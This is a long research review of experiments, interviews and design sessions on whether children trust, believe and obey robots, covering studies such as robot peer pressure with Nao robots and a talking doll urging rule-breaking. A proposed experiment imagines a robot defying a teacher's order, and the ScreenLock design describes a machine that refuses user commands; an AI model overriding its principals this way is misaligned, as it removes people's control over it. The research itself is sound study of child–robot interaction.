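The figure of 14 out of 17 comes from a real experiment, but it tested attentiveness rather than accuracy. In *Young children treat robots as informants* (2016), Breazeal, Harris and colleagues introduced 17 children aged three to five to two furry robots, Green and Yellow, at a preschool near Boston. Each robot described its favourite animal. One liked the "loma", for example, which had big antlers and could go for weeks without water. Neither robot made any mistakes, but only one looked at whoever was speaking. The other moved roughly as much, but at random moments, and seemed not to listen.

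When the experimenter brought out a strange animal, 14 of the children wanted to ask the attentive robot what the animal was called. The two robots then gave different names. Eleven children accepted the attentive robot's answer and three accepted the other's, while the remaining three did not answer or insisted on a name of their own. The 11-to-3 split falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

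The children did not seem to like the attentive robot any better. They gave the two robots almost the same number of stickers (2.38 and 2.44 on average), and most wanted to play with both again "a lot". Preschoolers can therefore like two robots equally and still prefer one as an informant. Afterwards, at least 15 of the 17 children could pick out each robot's favourite animal, and most recalled at least one fact about it. But none remembered either animal's name, so a child who accepts a new word from a robot in a test like this has not necessarily learned it.

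Brink and Wellman showed 60 three-year-olds two Nao robots, one accurate and one inaccurate. The children preferred to learn from the accurate one, and this preference was stronger among those who thought that the robots could think and make decisions. Brink and Wellman had already reported this link in a 2018 conference poster, *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*.

They then repeated the test with 47 other three-year-olds and two faceless machines that looked like plastic sea urchins. The machines had the same robotic voice as the Naos, but spoke only when a hand pulled a string. The children noticed which machine gave the right answers, yet did not consistently trust it afterwards. Brink and Wellman concluded that young children need to see some agency in a machine before its accuracy affects whether they trust it.

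That may be true, but the sea urchins differed from the Naos in several ways. They had no face or limbs, did not interact with the woman, and could not start talking on their own. Any of these differences could have lowered the children's trust. Danovitch and Alzahabi found that children aged three to five did rely on a computer that had been right over one that had been wrong. Preschoolers can therefore trust a machine without a humanoid body, although three-year-olds may be less likely to do so than five-year-olds.

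In *What? That's Not a Chair!*, Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues describe that computer experiment. They went on to test accuracy with two live robots at a daycare centre in Winnipeg. They recruited 21 children aged three to five. Two were too shy to take part, one was afraid of the robot, and one handed over every object instead of choosing, which left 17. Two identical Naos called Casey and Taylor sat on a table, and a research assistant in the room controlled them. When the experimenter held up a ball, for example, one robot named it correctly and the other said it was a chair.

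The experimenter then showed two unfamiliar kitchen or household objects at a time. The robots used the same invented word, such as "ferber", for different objects. When the experimenter asked for the ferber, the child had to decide which robot had used the word correctly. On average, the children handed over the accurate robot's object 70.6 per cent of the time, or in about 2.8 of the four rounds.

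To compare this average with chance, the researchers took into account how much the children's scores varied, which was a standard deviation of 32.2 percentage points. Dividing this by the square root of 17, the number of children, gives 7.8 points, roughly how far the average might stray through luck. The average was 20.6 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, or 2.6 times the 7.8 points. With 17 children, anything above about 2.1 times meets the usual standard for statistical significance.

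In the next test, each robot used the word "gilly" for a different object, and the experimenter then asked for a "cheena", a word neither had used. A child who believes the accurate robot should think its object is the gilly and hand over the other one. In an earlier experiment by Birch and colleagues, children had made this kind of inference with puppets. The children in Winnipeg picked the accurate robot's object 42.7 per cent of the time, which is not reliably below 50 per cent, so the puppet result did not replicate.

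This does not show that children trust robots less than puppets. Casey and Taylor looked and sounded alike, while the puppets in earlier studies were easier to tell apart. Geiskkovitch and colleagues also added a clean-up task between the two tests, so some children may have forgotten which robot had been wrong. The average also combines very different results for boys and girls. The ten boys mostly gave the expected answer, choosing the accurate robot's object only 20 per cent of the time, while the seven girls chose it 75 per cent of the time. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and groups this small can easily differ by chance.

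### Choosing between a robot and a person

Choosing an accurate robot over an inaccurate one is a weak test of children's trust, and in daily life a robot is more likely to contradict a parent or a teacher. In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (Baumann, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), three- and five-year-olds watched a video over Zoom of a Nao robot sitting beside a young woman. The robot named familiar objects correctly, while the woman called a car a book and a cup a dog. The two then gave different made-up names to things such as a roll of twine and the top of a turkey baster. Five-year-olds mostly accepted the robot's names, but three-year-olds showed no preference.

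The results were similar with new groups of children and Cozmo, a small robot shaped like a truck. The researchers also asked the children whether robots have organs or gears inside. The three-year-olds gave mixed answers, while the five-year-olds usually chose gears. So mistaking the robot for a living thing does not explain why the older children believed it.

Speech does not seem to be essential either. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, tested informants that did not talk. Five-year-olds sided with accurate robots even when the robots showed very little agency. Three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human.

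Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, gave each of 120 Singaporean preschoolers, aged three to five, a single informant rather than two competing ones. The informant, a robot or an adult, named familiar objects either correctly or incorrectly and then gave names for new ones. Children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate adult. Older children also trusted the inaccurate robot and the inaccurate adult about equally, but younger children trusted the inaccurate robot less than the inaccurate adult.

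This helps to explain why the three-year-olds in the Zoom study were undecided. If young children excuse a person's errors more readily than a robot's, they would have lost less trust in the inaccurate woman than in an inaccurate robot. The accurate robot would then have had only a small advantage, which an ordinary preference for people could cancel out.

In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed videos of a human and a robot to 111 children aged three to six. In one version both were reliable, in another only the human was, and in a third only the robot was. The children generally believed whichever one had been right. When both had been right, they tended to believe the robot.

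| Study | Ages | Informants | Whom children trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breazeal and colleagues | 3–5 | Attentive robot and inattentive robot | The attentive robot |
| Brink and Wellman | 3 | Accurate robot and inaccurate robot | The accurate robot |
| Geiskkovitch and colleagues | 3–5 | Accurate robot and inaccurate robot | The accurate robot in the simple test, neither in the harder one |
| Baumann and colleagues | 3 and 5 | Accurate robot and inaccurate human | Neither at age 3, the robot at age 5 |
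| Li and Yow | 3–5 | One robot or one human | Accurate robots and humans equally; younger children trusted inaccurate robots less than inaccurate humans |
| Stower and colleagues | 3–6 | Robot and human, one or both accurate | The accurate one, or the robot if both were accurate |

The preference for a reliable robot need not contradict the equal trust in Singapore, because the two methods measure different things. Testing one informant at a time can hide a small preference that a forced choice makes look large. Suppose that a girl would believe an accurate adult nine times out of ten, and an accurate robot just as often. If she is tested with each one separately, she will seem to trust them equally. But when they contradict each other, she can believe only one, and even a slight fascination with robots may lead her to choose the robot every time.

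The findings on age are harder to reconcile. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that in the experiment by Stower and colleagues, younger children preferred the robot more strongly and older children shifted towards the human, especially when the human was reliable. The older children's choices are compatible with those of the five-year-olds in the Zoom study, who sided with the robot only after hearing the woman make repeated absurd mistakes. But the younger children's preference for the robot conflicts with the caution of three-year-olds in the other studies. In the study by Stower and colleagues, parents guided the children through the survey at home, and the age range went up to six, but neither fact clearly explains the difference.

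Using video might also affect the results. A woman on a screen cannot respond to the child watching her, so she loses one of the advantages a person normally has over a machine. The children near Boston preferred a robot that paid attention, which suggests this loss could matter. *Shall I Trust You?* had children play in person with either a human or a robot, and found no substantial difference in trust. But a live robot can frighten or distract children. Three of the 21 children in Winnipeg were too shy or afraid to continue, so the results come from the bolder ones. None of these experiments gave children the same test both live and on video, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to the screen.

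### Forgiving mistakes

The robots in these experiments were either always right or always wrong, but real robots are usually right and sometimes make mistakes. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, studied what happens when an accurate informant becomes inaccurate. They had 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults play an eight-round word game online with a partner on video, either a Nao robot or a woman called Anne.

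In each round, the player saw a strange object and three made-up names. The partner picked a name, and the player could agree or choose another. The correct answer then appeared on the screen. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each wrong answer, some partners said they had made a mistake, and others added, "I am so sorry". A third kind pointed at the player and said, "ha ha I told you the wrong one."

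The table gives the percentage of players who agreed with their partner. With three names to choose from, a player who ignored the partner would agree about a third of the time, and one who thought the partner always lied would never agree. In round 1, the two figures are for the woman and the robot, with 84 players each. In the later rounds, the ranges cover the six combinations of partner and reaction, with 28 players each.

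| Round | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before any feedback | 61–62 | 80–82 |
| 6, after one wrong answer | 57–68 | 75–96 |
| 7, after two wrong answers | 7–43 | 39–64 |
| 8, after three wrong answers | 11–25 | 32–46 |

Most players believed the robot before they had any evidence that it knew the answers, and they still believed it after a single mistake. Whether the partner was a robot or a human made no overall difference at any age. After a second mistake, most groups of children agreed with their partner about as often as they would have if they had ignored the partner's answers. Agreement fell below that level only with the woman who boasted of tricking them, whose word two of 28 children accepted in round 7.

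Children lost trust faster in a partner that tricked them than in one that made honest mistakes. Adults did not, although they recognised that the trickster meant harm. The adults may have reasoned that a partner that had been right four times could be right again. They also played without an experimenter present, and a wrong answer in a game about made-up words may not have bothered them much.

Older children were more sceptical than younger ones, even in the first five rounds, when the partner was still right. In those rounds, the odds of agreeing with it fell by 26 per cent with each year of age. At that rate, if 80 per cent of four-year-olds accepted a name, about 62 per cent of seven-year-olds would. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that first graders take a word game more seriously than preschoolers do because they are learning to read and getting used to being right or wrong in class.

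The six- and seven-year-olds were also more willing to keep trusting a robot that apologised than a woman who apologised in the same words. Flanagan and colleagues think that children of this age may hear a person's apology as mere good manners, but take a robot's as sincere because they don't expect one. This finding needs to be replicated before it is used to design robots, because the researchers had originally planned a different analysis and the estimate is very imprecise. The odds of trusting the apologetic robot were about 3.3 times as high, but the data are compatible with values from 1.1 to 10.2.

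Flanagan and colleagues describe the effect of age as U-shaped, with preschoolers and adults more trusting than six- and seven-year-olds. The evidence for this shape is weaker than the evidence that adults differed from six- and seven-year-olds. The researchers subtracted each player's rate of agreement in the first five rounds from the rate in the last three. Agreement fell by 33 percentage points for adults and by 45 for six- and seven-year-olds, a reliable difference. The four- and five-year-olds did not differ reliably from either group on this measure.

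The children's trust did not depend on whether they believed that the robot could think or tell good from bad, unlike that of the three-year-olds in the experiment with the purple and orange Naos. The children in this experiment did trust the robot more if they believed that it knew the answers to many questions. Adults who saw more agency in the robot trusted it less. The link between perceived agency and trust may therefore weaken or even reverse with age, although the two experiments also differed in whether children had to choose between robots.

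The closest example of disobedience in these experiments is a partner that deliberately gives a wrong answer in a cooperative game. Children may rarely see a robot's errors as deliberate unless the robot says they are. Stower and colleagues found that children tended to say that an unreliable human informant did things on purpose, but not that an unreliable robot did. If an adult asks a robot to name a ball and it says "chair," a four-year-old will probably think the robot is confused rather than defiant.

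### Robots with a mind, a heart or a body

Past accuracy is not the only reason to believe an informant. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi showed six- to nine-year-olds pictures of Nao robots in different colours and told them only what each robot could do, giving no evidence of its accuracy. The Mind robot could remember things, work out how to do things and make choices. The Heart robot could feel happy, sad or loving, and knew what was nice and what was mean. The Body robot could feel hunger, pain and tiredness. A fourth robot could do none of these things.

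The researchers ran a first study with 95 children, then repeated it with 96 others. In the repeat, they also told the children what each robot could not do and checked that the children had understood. The table gives the average ratings from the repeat, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

| Question | Mind | Heart | Body | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How smart is it? | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 0.79 |
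| How much would you like to learn from it? | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 0.99 |
| How nice is it? | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 | 1.56 |
| How much would you want to be its friend? | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.27 |
| How similar is it to kids like you? | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 0.52 |

The children thought the Heart robot was the nicest but preferred to learn from the Mind robot, which suggests that a good impression in one respect did not shape all their other judgments. These distinctions became clearer with age. Six-year-olds already rated the Mind robot as smarter than the robot with no abilities, but children did not rate it as smarter than the Heart robot until they were about seven.

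In the last study, another 96 children chose between robots. Half answered factual questions much like those in the accuracy experiments. For example, the Heart robot might call an object a "modi" and the Mind robot a "toma", and the child decided which was right. From about age seven and a half, children chose the Mind robot more often than chance, with an estimated probability of at least 63 per cent. The odds of choosing it rose by 48 per cent with each year of age.

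The other children answered a social question. They heard that the robots had given different amounts of stickers, toys and cookies to a box for children who had none, and chose which robot's example to follow. They showed no preference between the Mind and Heart robots at any age. They also chose the Heart and Body robots equally often, so a reputation for kindness did not make children more likely to follow a robot's example.

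The social task may have been too vague to reveal a preference. The children never heard how much each robot gave, so they could not tell whether following the Heart robot meant giving one cookie or ten. This study also used the earlier descriptions, which did not say what the robots could not do. Some children may have assumed a robot that could remember and choose would also know about kindness.

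Other research suggests that children's trust in machines depends on the subject. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi cite experiments, including work by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch on voice assistants, in which children preferred technology as a source of plain facts but not of personal information. Children have also favoured machines for questions about history or other machines, but not for questions about emotions, morality, biology or psychology. An eight-year-old might well believe the daycare robot if it says that a ball thrown from the window could hit a car, but might pay less attention if it says that throwing the ball would be unkind.

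It is uncertain how well these findings apply to chatbots. A chatbot responds to what the child asks, much as the attentive furry robot seemed to, but it has no face or body. The robot experiments suggest that responsiveness helps and that a humanoid shape is not always necessary. But the children in the study by Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi were told what each robot's mind was like, whereas a child talking to a chatbot has to guess.

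### Trust in what a robot knows and in what it does

Children risk little by believing a robot about the name of an object. Trusting its conduct means expecting it to act well, for example when it carries something hot, or letting it tell them what to do. Its past accuracy may be a poor guide to this kind of trust.

In the clean-up task in Winnipeg, the experimenter put a red and a white sheet of paper on the table and said that it was time to tidy up. One robot said to put a basket of toys on the red sheet, and the other said to put it on the white one. The experimenter then asked the child where to put it. The first time, the children were almost evenly split between the accurate and the inaccurate robot. The second time, 76.5 per cent followed the inaccurate robot, which had earlier called a ball a chair.

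Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no reliable preference on either occasion, but the test statistics in their article do not match the percentages. If 13 of the 17 children did follow the inaccurate robot the second time, the coin-tossing calculation would barely count this as a reliable preference for it. Either way, the children who had believed the accurate robot about the ferber did not favour its instructions. They had little reason to, since knowing the word for a ball does not show that a robot knows where to put a basket. They may also have thought that the other robot deserved a turn.

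Adults can likewise follow a robot they have reason to doubt. Hoehl and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which people followed a robot during what seemed to be a real fire, with an alarm and smoke, even though half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Geiskkovitch and colleagues recount another in which adults reported less trust in a faulty robot but still carried out its odd requests, such as pouring orange juice into a plant. People who are under pressure or want to be polite may do what a robot says without believing it knows best.

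To measure whether children act on their trust, researchers have to give them something to do. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) had a human stranger give children aged three to six accurate or inaccurate information, and recorded whether the children would leave with that person and how long they hesitated. In a robot version, the robot could offer to lead the child to another room, with a parent's consent and an adult nearby. Naming games cannot test whether a child would go with a robot, or give in to several robots that all insisted on the same wrong answer.

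These experiments also do not show how obedience affects trust. The experimenters varied what the robots knew, how they behaved as listeners, how they reacted to their own wrong answers or what their minds were like, but never whether they carried out an order. Even the robot that got every name wrong answered whenever the woman asked. A child who prefers the accurate robot may therefore be choosing between two robots that seem equally obedient.

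An experiment could separate accuracy from obedience by making them conflict. Suppose a teacher hides a cake in a cupboard and orders two robots to tell the children that there is no cake. One robot obeys, but the other refuses and tells them where the cake is. When the children open the cupboard, they learn that only the disobedient robot told the truth. The experimenter could then ask the children which robot they would believe about the name of an unfamiliar animal, and which they would rather have looking after the classroom.

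## Experiments on whether children do what a robot says

Children can believe a robot without following its instructions, as happened in Winnipeg. So to learn whether a robot can lead children, researchers have to watch what the children do when it gives them a wrong answer, a bad idea or a request.

Asking children afterwards whether they copied a robot is a poor substitute for watching them. In *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025), a Nao robot led a miming game for 72 Italian pupils aged 9 to 14, in groups of four. Standing on the teacher's desk, it explained the rules and called out four actions, then mimed two in the usual way and two oddly. For "fly", it held its arms out and tilted like a glider instead of flapping. When asked whether they had imitated the robot, 69.8 per cent of the pupils said yes and 22.2 per cent said sometimes. On video, they made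 the odd gestures in only 43.8 per cent of trials, up from 21.5 per cent before the robot demonstrated them. Some pupils may have been thinking of the ordinary gestures, which nearly everyone made the same way as the robot. Pusceddu and colleagues also suspect that some gave the answer they thought was right, as pupils do at school.

The pupils seemed to follow each other more than the robot. In ten of the groups, one pupil usually moved first. When that pupil copied an odd gesture, the others did too in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent when the first pupil did not. This doesn't prove that the first pupil influenced the rest, because friends may have similar tastes. The robot did not have a teacher's authority, even though it stood on the teacher's desk. These pupils were learning to program Nao at the time, which may have made it less impressive to them.

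### Three robots that agree on a wrong answer

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines alongside actors who all gave the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but people went along with the actors about a third of the time. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues replaced the actors with three Nao robots.

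Forty-three children aged seven to nine took part at a primary school in the Plymouth area, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The experimenter called the task an eye test. In each of 18 rounds, a screen showed one line beside three others, and the child said which of the three was the same length. The robots answered first. In 12 rounds they all named the same wrong line, and in the other six they were right. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the child for a second and a half, to add a little pressure.

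Children who were alone got 87 per cent of the answers right, and those with the robots got 75 per cent, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*. When the robots were wrong, 74 per cent of the children's errors matched theirs. There were two wrong lines, so we would expect about half of the errors to match by chance.

The robots did influence the children, but less than some news stories suggested. Of the children's errors, 74 per cent matched the robots' answers. The journalist Bruce Bower instead wrote in Science News that the children agreed with three-quarters of the robots' wrong answers. If the accuracy figures are for the 12 rounds in which the robots were wrong, the average child made about three errors with the robots, two of which matched the robots' answers, and would have made one or two errors alone. In the other nine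 rounds, the child contradicted three robots that had just agreed with each other.

In the six rounds where the robots were right, the children beside them did no worse than those who were alone, so distraction does not explain the errors.

Vollmer and colleagues also tested 60 adults, 20 alone, 20 with three human actors and 20 with the robots. The actors made the adults less accurate, and 83 per cent of the errors in that group matched what the actors had said. The robots had no reliable effect. Adults questioned afterwards said they had assumed the robots were malfunctioning or not advanced enough to get the answer right. Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, thought the robots were "too small, too toylike" to influence them. Anna-Lisa Vollmer suggested in Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018) that children may see a robot of Nao's size as being on their own level.

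The study did not test children alongside three other children, because the researchers thought it impractical to find young actors who could give wrong answers convincingly. Adults gave these robots less weight than people, but we can't tell whether children also do. The difference between the age groups may therefore have less to do with robots than with children's general readiness to go along with a group.

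The experimenter called the robots by name and made eye contact with them as well as with the child while explaining the task, which may also have given the robots some authority. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the children may have been deferring to this adult, but argue that it would still count as peer pressure, since most robots will belong to somebody. That is a fair reply if the concern is that companies could use robots to influence children, but it is less helpful for learning whether children think a robot has any authority of its own.

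### A doll that recommends bad behaviour

In *My Doll Says It's OK*, Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) tested whether children would follow a machine that contradicted an adult's instruction. They used My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that looks and sounds like a toddler and cannot move or see. A researcher used a phone to control what the doll said.

Forty children aged 4 to 10 first answered five questions, each presented in a short video on a tablet, about whether something was "OK or not OK". Two were about moral matters, teasing and hitting another child. The other three were about conventions: taking out a toy at snack time, standing during story time and wearing a costume to daycare. Twelve of the children then played noughts and crosses with the doll, and 14 played with an adult who had been told to be silly and lose at least half the games. The remaining 14 had no partner.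 All the children then answered the questions again. Children with a partner heard the doll or adult say before each answer that the behaviour was OK, but the partner did not argue if the child disagreed.

Williams and colleagues counted how often children switched from "not OK" to "OK". Across all three groups, they switched on 31 per cent of the conventional questions and 15 per cent of the moral ones. Children partnered with the adult or the doll switched more often than those without a partner, though the doll's effect was weaker than the adult's and only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

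The doll had a statistically reliable influence on children's answers to the moral questions but not the conventional ones, while the adult had a reliable influence only on the conventional ones. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because children usually hold to moral judgments more firmly, as social domain theory predicts. But with 12 children and two moral questions, one or two children could have produced the pattern. The researchers also did not test whether the doll affected moral answers more than conventional ones, and they report that children with the doll switched almost equally often on both.

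Thirty-one of the children did the second task. The researcher gave each child a box with a treat inside, asked the child to wait without looking in it, and left the room for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to open the box, starting with a remark that there was a surprise inside and ending with a direct order to look.

| Partner | Children | Average wait before opening the box |
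|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 min 53 s |
| Doll | 8 | 4 min 58 s |
| Adult | 12 | 3 min 51 s |

Eight children opened the box early, and six of them were with the adult. Most of the children with the doll turned down its suggestions throughout, and only one admitted to wanting to look. One boy, called Casey in the paper, told the doll that it was being very naughty, moved the box away from it and explained that the researcher "told us we have to wait". He seemed to mean that the order applied to the doll too.

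This suggests that the children ranked the doll below the researcher. When the doll said that teasing was fine, no adult had just told them otherwise, and they risked nothing by agreeing. When it told them to open the box, they had to choose between obeying it and obeying the researcher. In the London study by Nobes and Pawson, children similarly thought that another child could not legitimately change an adult's rule. Williams and colleagues think some children treated Cayla as a younger child who still had to learn how to behave. The adult partner had more success, perhaps because one adult can plausibly relax another's rule.

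The evidence for this ranking is thin. Only eight children waited with the doll, and at most two of them opened the box, compared with six of the 12 who waited with the adult. Chance could produce that gap. Besides the researcher's order, the tasks differed in that children gave an opinion in one and had to act in the other. Cayla also looks like a toddler, so the children may have ignored her because she seemed like a small child, not because she was a machine. A robot as tall as Robovie might persuade more of them.

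Even when children switched their answers, they may not have done so out of respect for the doll's opinion. After Cayla said that teasing was OK, one child stared at it and chose "not OK", then agreed with it on the next three questions. Williams and colleagues wondered if children like this one were testing the doll to see how it would react. The children's ratings of the doll's truthfulness and intelligence also did not correlate with how often they changed their answers. One boy never followed its lead and often told it that it was wrong, but said afterwards that it always told the truth.

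### Suggestions and requests for help

Children are much more likely to do what a robot asks when the request fits what they are already doing. In *Children Comply with a Robot's Indirect Requests* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, 2014), 28 children aged seven and eight sorted pictures of aliens onto two planets by dragging them across a large touchscreen. A robot acting as the teacher slid an alien to the middle of the screen and said something like "How about this one with green arms?" It never directly told the children which alien to move.

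On average, each child moved the suggested alien straight away 11.3 times, and moved it later or not at all 1.1 times. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no reliable difference. The children evidently understood that a question could be a request, but following the request took little effort, because sorting aliens was all they could do and the robot had put one in front of them.

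The best evidence of compliance comes from the 82 times the robot made a suggestion while the child was already dragging a different alien. The children switched to the alien it suggested about 70 per cent of the time. Kennedy and colleagues read this as a sign that the children wanted to comply. The children may also have thought that a teacher who knew the sorting rule had a good reason for interrupting.

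A robot that asks for help puts the child in the stronger position. In a 2026 experiment, Flanagan and colleagues had 100 children aged 6 to 10 play a treasure-hunting game beside a small robot called Misty, which ran without a hidden operator. Four times, the robot said that its camera had disconnected or that it did not know which square to pick. It then asked half of the children, "Can you help me?" and told the other half that it would guess. In both groups, it told some children that the problem made it feel scared or stressed, and told the others only what was wrong.

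Nearly all the children whom the robot asked for help gave it advice about the game at least once (92 per cent of those with the robot that expressed feelings and all of those with the robot that did not). Afterwards, the children rated the robot's honesty and trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 2.72 for the robot that had asked for help and 2.43 for the one that had not. Whether the robot had expressed feelings made no reliable difference to trust.

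The robot's feelings did affect how close children felt to it, which the researchers measured with questions about comfort and friendship. Children felt closer to the emotional robot if it asked for help (2.56) than if it only said how scared it was (2.06). For the unemotional robot, asking made no reliable difference (2.32 and 2.40). Flanagan and colleagues compare the robot that said it was scared but didn't ask for help to a person who always complains and never seeks support.

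The children who trusted the robot more were no more willing to do things for it. After the game, the robot said it was going to sleep and asked each child to fetch its charging pad, which lay half hidden on another table. Children in all four groups were about equally likely to bring it. Older children brought it more often, probably because they could read the label and were more confident handling unfamiliar equipment.

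The request for help may not be the only reason children trusted the robot more. In the practice round, the robot that asked for help also did what the child suggested, while the other robot made its own choice. Children may have trusted the first robot partly because it listened to them, or even because it did as they said. If so, this would be indirect evidence that a robot's obedience affects trust, but the experiment was not designed to test that. Testing a robot that asked for advice and then ignored it would help to separate the effects of asking and obeying.

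### Whether children believe the robot or want to please

A child may follow a robot because they think it is right, or to please the robot or the adults, even if they think the robot is wrong or don't know whether it is right. Psychologists call the first kind of influence informational and the second normative.

When a task has no right answer, the wish to please is the more likely explanation for children doing what a robot wants. Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot experiment, reported in *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, in which 22 Parisian schoolchildren aged 6 to 11 made a necklace with a robot that could not handle the beads. Each time the child held up a bead, the robot silently acted either happy or sad. The children swapped the bead in 94 per cent of the trials where the robot looked sad and kept it in 89 per cent of those where the robot looked happy.

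No bead was correct, so the children were not deferring to the robot's knowledge. They may have felt sorry for it, or thought a partner deserved a say in a shared necklace. They may also have assumed that reacting to the robot was the point of the game, since its mood was the only feedback they got. Zibetti and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these motives, because they did not interview the children.

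A more likeable robot is not always more persuasive, though. In the game described in *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!*, changing how a robot framed the task affected how much children liked the robot, but not how competent or trustworthy they thought it was. The change also had no reliable effect on whether they followed the robot's suggestions.

Asch's line task is supposed to isolate the wish to fit in, because anyone can see the right answer. The answer was less obvious to the children in Plymouth, who got about one round in eight wrong even when alone. A child who was unsure about two similar lines might reasonably have taken the three robots' confident answers as evidence.

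One way to tell these motives apart is to let children answer in private. Haun and Tomasello, in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, found that four-year-olds often repeated an obvious error after three other children made it in public. A follow-up experiment showed they had not changed their real judgment. The children in Plymouth all answered aloud in front of the robots and the experimenter. If they had instead pointed to a line where neither could see, and the errors had disappeared, we would know they had only been going along with the robots.

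Teenagers showed the clearest sign of believing a robot in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026). In the study, 22 Swedish students with an average age of 16.5 solved a geometry problem with a talking robot head. The robot insisted that one angle was four times the size of another, when it was twice the size. All but one of the students had already given the right relationship or named the theorem behind it. Three gave way at once, 11 gave way after the robot argued its case, and eight held out. The robot kept its voice neutral and never claimed that other students agreed with it, so its arguments probably explain much of its influence.

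The students also rated their trust in the robot's mathematical knowledge. Those who gave way after arguing trusted it more at the end of the session than at the start, and those who held out trusted it less. Politeness alone would not explain the rise, although some students may have raised their ratings to justify having given in. About ten minutes later, away from the robot and before anyone had told them that it was wrong, the two groups' ratings were much closer again. This may be because the last question was worded slightly differently, or because the added trust was already fading. The results may not apply to younger children, who might be less able to follow the arguments and more anxious to agree. Giving way may not be peculiar to teenagers either, since González-Oliveras and colleagues note that adults have conformed to robots in some experiments, though not in most.

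Children might also follow a robot to please the adults running the study, but deference to adults is not the only reason they conform. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (Li, Britvan and Tomasello, 2021) asked 104 children aged three and a half to choose items for a tea party, then had them hear someone recommend different ones. The children switched more often when the speaker said the alternative was the proper thing to use than when the speaker only said they liked it, whether the speaker was an adult or another child. Cayla, which only ever said what it thought was OK, might have had more influence if it had said "this is how we do it here."

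Even so, in most of these experiments an adult had introduced the robot and set up the activity, so children who ignored the robot might have felt they were letting the adult down. The children with Cayla and the box could not obey both Cayla and the adult, and nearly all obeyed the adult. To test whether a robot has authority of its own, researchers would need to have it give orders that no adult has approved or forbidden, preferably after the adults have left the room.

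## Interviews, design sessions and observation: who children think should be in charge

Experiments in which a robot gives children instructions show how much it influences them, but not whether they think it should. Some researchers have asked children directly, in interviews or in design sessions where children help plan a machine and explain their choices. Others have watched what children do when a machine they are trying to control does not follow their instructions.

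### When a robot may take control

Pu, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Who's the Boss?*, used a 75-minute design session with 17 children aged six to nine to explore when the children thought a robot should take control, share it or leave it to someone else. They also presented the robot as a teacher, a classmate or a mentee (a learner whom the child guides).

The children generally resisted the idea of a robot in control. They objected most in areas that adults already regulate and in areas that involved their own skills or self-expression. They were more open to it where they felt less competent or where the robot could take control from an adult.

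Children rejected a robot's control in areas that adults regulate but accepted a robot in place of an adult, perhaps because they saw robots as less legitimate authorities than humans. A seven-year-old might not want a robot nagging her about bedtime as well as her father, but might be happy for it to take over from him if she expects to get away with more. If this explanation is right, children can accept a robot's control without believing that it has a right to be in charge.

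The robot's role also mattered. The children granted a teacher robot autonomy, expected a classmate robot to behave as an equal, and expected a mentee robot to defer to them. This resembles Laupa and Turiel's finding that children accept orders from another child whom a teacher has put in charge. But a teacher usually has both more knowledge and a higher position than a learner, so the children may have been responding to either. Researchers could separate the two by describing a teacher robot that is new to the subject, or a mentee robot that already knows it well.

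Children's resistance to letting robots decide matters of self-expression fits Nucci's finding that children treat things like hairstyles and hobbies as their own business. If a child won't let a robot choose what she draws because she thinks nobody else should choose, she isn't objecting to robots in particular.

Who should direct an activity and whether a robot may refuse an order are separate questions. A child who expects a mentee robot to defer would probably be annoyed if it refused to colour in a picture, but might still want it to refuse to hit someone. Similarly, a child might let a teacher robot act on its own without letting it overrule a parent. A robot that sends a child to bed while her parents are out is using their authority, but it is defying them if they have said she can stay up. The children saw robots as less legitimate authorities than people, so they would probably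 side with the parents if a robot defied them, though this is an inference from their more general views.

A session like this can reveal distinctions that researchers might not have thought to put in a questionnaire, such as the one between a robot that adds to adult control and one that replaces it. It cannot show how common a view is. Suppose 12 of the 17 children had said that a teacher robot may decide what the class does next. Even if the researchers had chosen the 17 at random, the true share among all such children could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 90 per cent.

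Teenagers have even designed a robot to control their own screen use. *Robots For Everyday Life* (Ibrahim and Reynolds-Cuéllar, 2026) reports a three-hour workshop with 14 participants from an after-school programme, 13 of high-school age and one aged 18 or over. The participants brought photographs from their daily lives and described the difficulties they faced before anyone mentioned robots. One group felt they were becoming addicted to screens and invented the ScreenLock400, which would cover the computer or keyboard after a preset time. The user would wear a tracker so that the robot could detect when they had left the area.

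A lock that opened whenever its user asked would be useless, so this design seems to need a machine that refuses commands. But the participants wanted its authority to cover only screen time. They called some interactions with such robots "hostile but necessary", and still wanted to understand, predict and limit what the robot did. A user who sets her own time limit has agreed to the refusal in advance, unlike the children in Warsaw whose robot would not imitate a cat. Only one group proposed this design, and the participants were much older than the children in most studies of robots and obedience.

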